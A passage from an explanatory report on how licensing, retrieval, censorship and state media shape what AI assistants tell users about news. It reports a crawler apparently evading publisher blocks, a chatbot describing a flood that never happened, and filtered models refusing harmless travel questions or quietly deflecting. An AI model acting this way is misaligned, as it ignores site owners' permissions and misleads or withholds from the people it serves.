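GPT-4o recognised more of the paywalled text in older books than in newer ones. Given one older and one newer book picked at random, it had a 0.82 chance of recognising more of the older one's paywalled text, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.54 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model, and 0.56 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller one. The GPT-4o result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.96, partly because the comparison included only five newer books. Tim O'Reilly, who co-wrote the paper, also runs the books' publisher.

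If GPT-4o did train on these books, the text may have come from LibGen, an online library of pirated books that held all of them, or from excerpts on other sites. An assistant without a licence may therefore still have learned from the text, so it is risky to attribute differences between licensed and unlicensed companies' assistants to the licence. The smaller GPT-4o Mini didn't seem to recognise the books, even though OpenAI gives both models the same cut-off date. It may have trained on different data, or it may have retained less of the same data.

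Recognising a paragraph also doesn't mean that a model uses its contents to answer questions. Rosenblat and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4o gave better answers about the books' subjects, or whether its answers differed from those of a model that hadn't been trained on the books.

### Which newspapers assistants cite

Retrieval is easier to study from outside because assistants often show links to their sources. *Revealed* (2026) summarises an audit by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. IPPR put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, with personalisation turned off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the tests took place in October and November 2025. Claude wrote the questions, and IPPR counted only links in the body of an answer.

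ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the UK's most popular and trusted news outlet. The *Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers, and Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5%. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions, so 52.5% is 32 answers, and allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 65%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between that rate and the zero for ChatGPT and Gemini.

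The contrast between Gemini and AI Overviews is especially useful because Google makes both. The BBC, which has tried to keep AI companies away from its content, was missing from Gemini but common in AI Overviews. This is probably because publishers could keep their pages out of Gemini, but could only keep them out of AI Overviews by giving up visibility in search. The difference is good evidence that permissions can change which sources an assistant cites, and here the permission applied to one product rather than the whole company.

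But a block works only if companies obey it. The BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawler and had threatened to sue the company, yet it was Perplexity's most-cited news source. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers. Perplexity said it respected websites' instructions and had updated its agreements with outside suppliers so that they would too.

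### Whether licences explain the citations

The evidence about licences is weaker. The *Guardian*, which had a deal with OpenAI, was ChatGPT's top source, but Gemini cited it almost as often. It is unclear whether the OpenAI deal explains the ranking, or whether the newspaper had terms with Google as well.

Google did have a deal with the *Guardian*. The paper had been taking money from Google in Britain since July 2022 through News Showcase, which pays publishers for content that appears in Google's news products (Ponsford, 2022, *Guardian takes Google cash and signs up to News Showcase*). By March 2023, Google had signed up every national newspaper publisher in the country (Turvill, 2023, *Mail publisher DMGT signs deal with Google to join News Showcase*). The payments don't obviously explain why Gemini preferred the *Guardian*, because all its national competitors could get them too.

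Google later made a more specific arrangement. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, published on 10 December 2025, Google executives Stein and Zaidi (2025) named the *Guardian* among the publishers in a paid pilot of AI features in Google News. *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing* (Gehan) reports that the pilot also offers publishers promotion in Gemini. The trade publication Press Gazette noted that Google, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, didn't describe its arrangements as licensing (Ponsford, 2025, *Google announces AI deals with publishers*). But Google announced the pilot after IPPR had finished testing. Google and the *Guardian* may have agreed terms before the announcement, but there is no public evidence that they did.

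Other explanations seem at least as likely. The *Guardian* publishes a lot and its website is free to read, so search systems can easily find and read its articles. It would probably rank highly in many assistants' results even without a deal.

A licence also doesn't guarantee citations. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI covers the *Sun*, but ChatGPT cited the paper in only 1% of answers. ChatGPT's citations of Reddit collapsed in August 2026 even though OpenAI had licensed its posts. To isolate the effect of a licence, researchers would need to track an outlet's citations before and after it signed, and compare them with those of similar outlets that didn't sign. IPPR took a single snapshot, so it couldn't make that comparison.

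### Canadian news without search

In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University came closer to measuring what assistants say. They collected 2,267 prominent Canadian news stories published between January 2024 and February 2026, turned each into a question, and put the questions to eight models with web search off. They tested a cheap model and an advanced one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

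The models showed at least some knowledge of the Canadian news story in 74% of their answers about events from before their training data ended, but did much worse on later events. No Canadian news organisation had a licensing agreement comparable to those of British and American publishers, and several of the largest were suing OpenAI. The models had evidently learned a good deal of Canadian news without a licence, whether from newspapers' own sites, news agencies, Wikipedia or elsewhere. But the researchers chose the most widely covered stories, which a model is most likely to pick up from several places, and didn't test local news.

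Among the cheap models, Gemini showed some knowledge of 94% of the earlier stories, Grok 90%, ChatGPT 89% and Claude only 32%. Bridgman and Owen attribute the difference to Claude's tendency to decline to answer when it is unsure, so its low figure may not mean that Anthropic lacked Canadian data. Results for the later stories support this explanation. None of the models could have learned about those events in training, yet ChatGPT's cheap model gave a substantive answer to 72% of the questions and Claude's to 7%. About 69% of ChatGPT's substantive answers were wrong. For example, when asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which began when a water main broke, it described a flash flood that never happened.

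Post-training can therefore produce the same pattern that people fear from exclusive data. One assistant gives a detailed account of an event and the other gives none, although neither was trained on any text about it. The detailed account is probably false, but a parent in Wexley would otherwise have no way to tell this from a difference in sources.

The models' training data also ended at different times, in May 2024 for OpenAI's cheap model and in February 2025 for Anthropic's. Without search, the first model lacked nine months of news from every publisher, a much larger gap than any single licence would create.

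### Canadian news with search

For the second part of the audit, Bridgman and Owen turned search on. They chose 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven Canadian outlets, and asked the four cheap models ordinary questions about their subjects. They then used another language model to judge whether each answer contained any of the article's distinctive reporting, such as its main findings or the people it named.

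Gemini's answers did so for 81% of the articles, Claude's for 72%, Grok's for 59% and ChatGPT's for 54%. The standard was generous, since most of these answers paraphrased only part of the reporting and about half differed from the article in some way. Some of those differences will have been mistakes, while others may have come from other outlets' accounts of the same story.

The results for paywalled articles are the most relevant to exclusive data. The models covered distinctive reporting from 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones, a difference that could easily be chance given the number of answers. The models probably found the same story on a free site in most cases. But some of their search records pointed directly to paywalled pages, and the answers repeated long passages from them, so a paywall may not always keep an assistant's search system out.

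Facts reported by one outlet can reach an AI assistant through another. The *Toronto Star* reported that a developer had cancelled a condominium project at Cloverdale Mall. When Bridgman and Owen asked the consumer version of Claude about the subject, it found facts from the *Star*'s story but credited *Toronto Life*, which is free to read. It didn't reproduce the *Star*'s most distinctive reporting. Counting citations would suggest that Claude hadn't used the *Star* at all, and checking the main facts would suggest that this made little difference to its answer.

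Copying helped less with French-language news. In the consumer products, neither ChatGPT nor Claude found the one Radio-Canada article that the researchers tried. Both found the article by La Presse Canadienne, a French-language news agency, but only through an English version. Two articles are too few to prove much, but fewer outlets are likely to repeat a story in a language with fewer readers.

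### Sources cited and claims made

IPPR measured which sources four assistants cited, not whether their answers made different claims, so its results don't show that ChatGPT and AI Overviews gave their users different facts. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, assistants answered most questions about BBC stories correctly while almost never citing the BBC.

The reverse can also happen: two assistants could both cite the *Courier*'s story, and only one of them mention the neglected roof.

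| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Websites in the training data | Correct answers on tests |
| de la Rosa and colleagues | Books and newspapers in the training data | Language skills and knowledge |
| Oji and colleagues | Mentions of chosen subjects in the training data | Correct answers about those subjects |
| Rosenblat and colleagues | Whether a book came out before the training data ended | Recognition of its wording |
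| IPPR | The assistant | Sources cited |
| Bridgman and Owen, without search | The model and the date of the event | Knowledge of a story, and outlets named |
| Bridgman and Owen, with search | The model, the outlet and the wording of the question | Reporting covered, and sources named or linked |

None of these studies combines a known difference in data with a comparison of everything the answers say, and the argument about licences needs both. In the training experiments, researchers controlled the data but mostly scored multiple-choice tests. The audits covered real products that differed in many ways at once. Bridgman and Owen checked answers against a source article but not against one another, so they could have missed cases where two models covered different parts of the same article. None of the studies in the table measured framing.

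Citations also depend on how people ask. In the Canadian audit, the models named the original outlet in only 1–16% of answers when the question was general and didn't request sources, but in 74–97% when the question named the outlet and asked for citations. Naming an outlet that is already in the question is easy, but wording can still change citations a great deal even when an assistant has access to the same data.

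The evidence so far suggests that exclusive training data will rarely change an assistant's account of a well-covered event. It is more likely to matter for specialised fields and for subjects that few people write about. Exclusive retrieval probably matters most for very recent and local stories, but this is an inference that nobody has tested directly.

### An experiment that would settle the question

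The cleanest test would be to ask one model the same questions with and without a single licensed source. For retrieval, a company could run its assistant twice on the same day, once as normal and once with the source removed from its search index. Copies and rewritten versions on other sites should stay in the index, since a competitor without a licence could read those too. The model, its post-training and its standing instructions would be identical, so the source would be the only systematic difference.

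The experiment would need questions about stories that only the licensed source covered, stories it reported first, and events that everyone covered. The company should ask them an hour, a day and a week after publication to see how quickly the facts spread. It should also remove an unrelated source of similar size as a control, for the same reason that Oji and colleagues removed random sentences.

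Because an assistant's answers vary anyway, the company would have to ask each question many times and compare the claims by Wright and colleagues' method. Let $d(X,Y)$ be the average share of claims that appear in only one of two answers, when one comes from condition $X$ and the other from condition $Y$. If $W$ means with the source and $O$ means without it, the effect of the source is

$$d(W,O) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(W,W) + d(O,O)\right].$$

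Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers written with the source differ in 40% of their claims, two written without it differ in 36%, and an answer written with it differs from one written without it in 50%. Ordinary variation then accounts for 38 percentage points, the average of the first two figures, and the source accounts for the other 12. The company should count contradictions separately, because an answer that gives the wrong date for a closure does more harm than one that leaves out the size of the vote.

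Readers who don't know which condition an answer came from could score its framing by recording which cause it gives first, whom it quotes and how much space it gives each side. They should look particularly at answers that contain the same claims, since a missing fact can't explain a difference in framing between them.

Adding a second company's model would show how much of the difference between assistants comes from data. Suppose that, with the *Courier*, 70% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's give the neglected roof as the reason for the closure. Without the *Courier*, the figures are 20% and 10%. Access to the newspaper then changes the share by 50 percentage points, and the choice of model changes it by only 10. If instead the gap between the models were large and the effect of access small, licences would explain little of the difference between assistants.

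The experiment would also need many more questions than IPPR asked. If a source changes the facts in 3% of answers, 100 questions would reveal about three cases, and there would be a 5% chance of finding none. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}100$$

questions for each kind of story.

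Testing a training licence this way would be much more expensive. A company could follow Fan and colleagues by adding the archive only in the last stage of training, then compare the result with a copy of the model trained on other text instead. It should use a model large enough to remember rare facts from the archive, and check how often each fact appears elsewhere in the training data before asking both versions about it.

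AI companies have a commercial reason to run tests like these before they pay for an archive, and some may have done so privately. Outsiders can try a rough version for retrieval, because Anthropic's search tool for developers lets them exclude chosen websites. They could compare answers with and without any outlet the tool can normally read, but they couldn't test an outlet whose articles are available only to a competitor.

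## What national and regional models show

Chinese and Russian assistants are the clearest existing example of AI giving people different accounts of the world. Training data explains some of the difference, but law and post-training seem to explain more, at least for the refusals that set Chinese assistants apart.

### Chinese assistants on sensitive subjects

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

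In Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range.

The wrong answers involved missing facts, contradictions and differences in framing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

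The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2025, but newer Chinese products behave similarly. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The audit used only ten claims, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). Most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to respond, so the 53% overstates how often they told users something false.

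### Law and post-training

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it releases a service that could influence public opinion. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to the think tank CEIAS.

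A company can obey such rules by choosing its training data, post-training the model to refuse, or adding a filter that blocks certain questions. Chinese companies appear to do all three. After a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking sensitive content.

Pan and Xu made two comparisons to test whether training data alone could explain the refusals. First, the Chinese models refused much less often on thirty less sensitive questions, though a general lack of skill or data should have hurt them there too. Second, the models were only a little more forthcoming when asked in English, though they should have been much more forthcoming if they refused mainly because of what they had read in Chinese. The difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese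 and American models.

The timing also fits, since the version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the rules took effect and refused far less often than the other Chinese models. But ChatGLM began as an academic project, which could also explain the difference, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the law caused the refusals.

Other tests suggest that the models have often learned the facts they leave out. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. A model that can explain in English what happened at Tiananmen Square has evidently learned about it, so its refusal to do so in Chinese is good evidence of post-training or a filter. Steering is weaker evidence, because a model could also learn a slanted account from Chinese text.

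Filters can make a model refuse harmless requests, which missing data would not do. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because an inscription on nearby rocks praises Mao Zedong.

Counting only refusals probably understates the restrictions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models tend to refuse openly in English but deflect or help only partially in Chinese. Deflections and partial answers made up 23% of their responses to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. A user who gets a deflection may not realise that the assistant has left anything out.

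### Russian assistants

The best-known test of a Russian assistant comes from Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome. He asked six chatbots about seven Russian narratives on the war in Ukraine, such as the false claim that the Bucha massacre was staged, and published the results in January 2026. The chatbots were Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Alice, from the Russian technology company Yandex (Euronews, 2026). He asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers.

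In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's narrative in six of seven answers, according to Respublica. Samokhodskyi describes it telling users that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing. In English, Alice refused to answer six of the seven questions. Seven questions are too few for a precise rate, but they show that one product can respond very differently to people using different languages.

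A filter seems to have stopped Alice from answering in English, since it answered the same questions in Russian. The Russian answers are harder to explain. Yandex may have trained the model to give them, the model may have learned them from Russian news sites, or its search tool may have found them that day.

Alice may once have been less outspoken. In May 2024, Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging political questions, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Yandex's model and another Russian model, GigaChat, very often refused to answer when asked about political figures in Russian. The later test used different questions, and nobody has asked the same ones throughout, so it is unclear whether Yandex gave in to officials who wanted a more patriotic assistant.

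Russian image generators give a clearer example of filtering. In *Generic visuality of war* (2025), the Russian model Kandinsky blocked 49% of requests for pictures of the war, while the American model Midjourney blocked none. Kandinsky also blocked some requests to show Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, which is the Kremlin's term. This suggests a crude filter on anything about the war, because a model that had only absorbed Russian propaganda should have produced those pictures.

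### State media in training data

Governments can also influence assistants they don't regulate, because American companies train their models on text from all over the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence from Chinese newspapers to American assistants.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages from 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. That is 41 times the number that come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the subject.

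Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the rest, much as blogs copied the *New York Times* articles that Fan and colleagues found in their training text. A developer who excluded every state outlet would therefore still train on most of this material. The makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, also filter Russian text by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian pages on some subjects mostly give the state's view because the law suppresses other views.

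Waight and colleagues also gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, so their developers had probably trained them on this text.

None of this shows that the text changes a model's answers. Comparing commercial models couldn't show it either, because they differ in both data and post-training. Waight and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which only the data varied. They took Llama 2, an American model trained on very little Chinese, and continued training separate copies on different Chinese text. One copy was trained on articles that followed government scripts, and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first set by subject, year and length. A third was trained on ordinary web pages.

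They then gave every copy the same post-training, using a set of English instructions to teach it to answer questions. Since the copies also had the same starting point, any systematic difference between them had to come from the Chinese text. The ordinary web pages show how much any Chinese text would change the answers, and the matched articles show whether the scripts have an effect beyond that of other state-controlled news on the same subjects.

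The copies answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and a language model judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on web pages answered yes to the researchers' example question, "Is China an autocracy?", while the copy trained on scripted news answered no and described China's system as a form of democracy.

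This is the strongest evidence so far that training data can change an assistant's judgements and framing, which the experiments that removed news text didn't measure. But the effect could be much smaller in a commercial model. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text to balance the new articles, and the articles came last in training, when text tends to have the most influence. The researchers got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but still don't know how closely their method resembles what companies do.

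### One assistant in different languages

If Chinese state media influence American models, they should be more favourable to China's government when prompted in Chinese. Waight and colleagues tested this by having nine research assistants compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing the language of each prompt. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other subjects, which is about what chance would produce.

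The gap was larger in more capable models. A language model judged the answer to the Chinese prompt to be more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, it was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These versions all date from 2024 or earlier, but according to the paper, published in May 2026, the pattern also held for the newest models at that time.

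The researchers then looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. Where the press is less free, models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the models were slightly more critical in the local language. This is only a correlation, but it held when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

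A government that floods its own newspapers with repeated phrases to influence its citizens may also influence foreign assistants by accident. Fortune (2026) noted that the research didn't show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models.

Language also matters where there is no propaganda to blame. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published tests of up to 33 models on climate science in 13 languages. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the models averaged 88.6% in English and did about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese. They scored 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same in each language, the average model must have answered at least

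$$88.6 - 78.3 = 10.3$$

questions in every 100 correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili. A shortage of text in Swahili is the obvious explanation, and the report calls for more local data, but these scores alone can't show whether the models lacked the facts or were just worse at understanding the questions.

Pan and Xu's comparison suggested that the company behind a model matters more than the language of the question. Similarly, Waight and colleagues found that when DeepSeek and GPT-4o both answered in Chinese, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of prompts. That figure measures how consistently the two models differ, but not by how much.

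### Retrieval and foreign propaganda

An assistant with search can also repeat a government's claims because they appear in its search results. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. For example, Mistral's assistant said in Mandarin that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, citing China's state news agency, Xinhua, but in English it found no credible evidence of this.

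Lin and Blachez blame the chatbots' worse results in Mandarin on the Mandarin websites they relied on. The Mistral example supports this explanation, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The results for each chatbot are also based on very few answers. Meta's assistant repeated false claims in 10% of its English answers (two of 20) and 25% of its Mandarin answers (five of 20).

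The subject seemed to matter at least as much as the language. Chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media make up more of the search results.

A study of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine supports the same conclusion. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 prompts in five Western European languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 18% of the answers, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, reports that the language made little difference, but that questions about NATO and peace talks drew many more pro-Kremlin links than questions about refugees. The small effect of language is consistent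 with the findings on Chinese, since all five languages have plenty of independent news about the war.

A chatbot can cite a state outlet without accepting its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 15 recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots answered two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

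In NPR's test, the chatbots cited state-linked sites about as often as search engines listed them, but were more likely than a page of search results to challenge a false story. This lends some support to Matthews and Williams, who expect assistants to pull people towards the same facts. However, NPR tested only in English, the language in which reliable reports are easiest to find.

Products that summarise search results did worse and differed more. Google's AI Overviews debunked the stories most of the time, while the summaries on Microsoft's Bing usually did not. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its failure rate is uncertain. Still, two American companies seem to have given people quite different accounts of the same events, and the difference can be explained without censorship or an exclusive licence.

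### How far the comparison with licences holds

Governments can order a company to restrict its assistant's answers, while a licence only controls who may use a text. Their effects overlap only where assistants differ because of their data.

| Cause | What governments do | What an exclusive licence does |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Tell companies what assistants must not say | Nothing comparable |
| Post-training | Lead companies to train models to refuse or deflect | Nothing comparable |
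| Training data | Remove some text and produce a great deal of other text | Adds text to one company's model and withholds it from rivals |
| Retrieval | Fill search results on subjects with little independent coverage | Lets one assistant find pages that others cannot |

The refusals by Chinese assistants therefore say little about licences. A licence gives assistant B no reason to refuse to discuss Hill Street School.

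Censorship withholds facts much more thoroughly than a licence does. China's censors remove copies of a report as well as the original, whereas anyone may rewrite the facts in a licensed article. Yet the American models in Pan and Xu's study answered nearly all the sensitive questions in Chinese, usually with the main facts right, presumably because they had learned those facts from text that Chinese censors couldn't reach. If a government can't keep these facts from foreign models, a publisher will struggle to keep a widely reported fact from a rival assistant. But many of the study's questions concerned dissidents and protests that foreign journalists had covered, so the comparison is less reassuring for obscure events that they don't cover, such as those at Wexley's school board.

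The Llama experiment is more relevant, because a company that licenses an archive also adds text to its model. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. A large English-language newspaper meets few of these conditions, since its reporters don't work from a common script and many others cover the same events. A dominant publisher in a small language could meet more of them. If only one AI company had that publisher's archive, its assistant might adopt the publisher's framing of national politics while rival assistants didn't.

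Licences could also make state media more influential. State outlets rarely charge readers, whereas independent publishers increasingly use paywalls, block crawlers or sue AI companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search on some dispute could find 100 articles, ten of them from state media. If independent publishers license 60 of the others to one company and block its rivals, state media's share of what a rival can read rises from 10% to

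$$\frac{10}{100 - 60} = 25\%.$$

The rival might still recognise the state articles as propaganda, as most chatbots did in NPR's test, but it would have fewer independent reports to check them against. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that retrieving from state media aimed at foreign audiences made models' answers differ more between languages. The risk is probably greatest in languages with little other text. State media already make up 17.8% of the Uyghur web pages in the collections the study examined, so losing even a few independent Uyghur sites would matter more than losing a large English-language newspaper.

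## Do users of different assistants come to believe different things?

Nobody seems to have given people different assistants for a few months and then compared what they believed. The closest evidence comes from experiments with social media feeds and television channels, and from tests in which chatbots talked to simulated users. It suggests that people learn different facts from sources that cover different facts, but that few people yet rely on assistants enough for their choice of assistant to matter much.

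### What filter-bubble research found

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised search results and feeds would put people in "filter bubbles", where algorithms mostly show them what they are likely to agree with. Researchers have since found that feeds change what people see, but have had much more trouble showing that this changes what people believe.

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied the browsing records of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online in spring 2013. They scored each news site by the share of its readers who voted Republican, which they estimated from where the readers lived. The BBC scored 0.30 and Fox News 0.59. They measured segregation as the expected difference between the scores of the sites two randomly chosen people visited.

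People who reached stories through social media or search were further apart on this measure than people who went straight to a news site. The difference was slight for reporting and larger for opinion pieces. But social media and search also showed people more from the side they usually avoided. Neither effect was large, because 75% of the reading was ordinary reporting that people found by going directly to a site, usually a mainstream one. The participants were volunteers who had installed a Microsoft toolbar in Internet Explorer. Flaxman and colleagues measured only what people read, not what they believed.

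Experiments during the 2020 US election measured both. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes one conducted with Facebook's owner, Meta. For three months, Facebook gave a lower rank to posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups in the feeds of some of the 23,377 consenting users. These sources then supplied 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, and only a few from the other side.

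The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.

One likely reason is that Facebook users don't see much news. It made up 6.7% of what the median user saw. If the experiment reduced like-minded news in the same proportion as everything else, it replaced only

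$$0.067 \times (0.537 - 0.362) \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2%, of a typical feed with news from somewhere else. The participants also still had television, newspapers and each other.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Nor did attitudes change in an experiment that reduced the number of reshared posts people saw, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

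*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that did find an effect. In it, 4,965 active American users were paid to stick to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Some of them also recorded the posts in both feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% of those in the algorithmic feeds, which contained more posts by political activists and more conservative content.

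People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on some current issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalty and their hostility to the other party stayed the same. People who switched in the other direction didn't measurably change their opinions.

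Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after turning it off. If so, the Meta experiments may have missed an earlier effect, because they turned off an algorithm that people had already been using. But people choose their own feed on X, and only 1,206 participants had chosen the chronological one. Those participants may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

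The results from X and Facebook are also closer than they look. Across all the questions about policy and current news, X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, which is about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Feeds may well have effects of about this size, which would be hard to detect in most experiments.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Feeds mostly rearrange posts from a common pool. The American cable channels Fox News and CNN often covered different facts, so they are more like two assistants with different sources. Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for a month and tested what they learned (*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025).

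Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN, and recruited 763 people who were willing to switch. Of these, 92% called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 of them received $15 an hour to watch CNN in September 2020, while the other 459 were not paid to watch. The paid viewers averaged 5.8 hours a week. They had to pass quizzes about the programmes and answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average, as Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

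That month, CNN concentrated on the severity of the pandemic and Trump's handling of it. Fox concentrated on racial protests and told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries. CNN also had gaps, giving less coverage to the agreements Trump had helped arrange between Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", in which each channel reports the facts that suit its side and its viewers never hear the others.

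Three days after the payments stopped, the paid viewers were less likely than the others to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID at its rallies, or that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. They had also learned less of what Fox was reporting.

The broader politics of the Fox News viewers who switched to CNN changed much less. Their rating of Trump on a "feeling thermometer" fell by three points, but the switch had no effect on how they voted. Their attitudes to policing, race and climate change stayed largely the same, according to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

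After watching CNN, participants also became less likely to agree that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, but their opinion of CNN didn't improve. This supports the argument that people can discover what one source leaves out by consulting another, even one they distrust, although these participants had to be paid $15 an hour to do so.

Two months later, most of the paid viewers had gone back to Fox, and their opinions had returned almost completely to what they were before. Lempinen doesn't report whether they still knew the facts they had learned. The return suggests that people's views stay different only if they keep using different sources. Fox and CNN viewers do, and so would people who stayed with different assistants for years.

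There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect from data licences. First, the paid viewers watched more than 20 hours of CNN in under four weeks, whereas someone who asks an assistant a few questions about the news spends minutes on it. Second, Fox and CNN leave out facts that hurt their own side, so each network's omissions consistently favour that side. The gaps that licences create depend on who signed with whom, and will often have nothing to do with politics. For example, an assistant without the *Wexley Courier* will miss both good and bad news about the school board.

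### Who gets news from assistants

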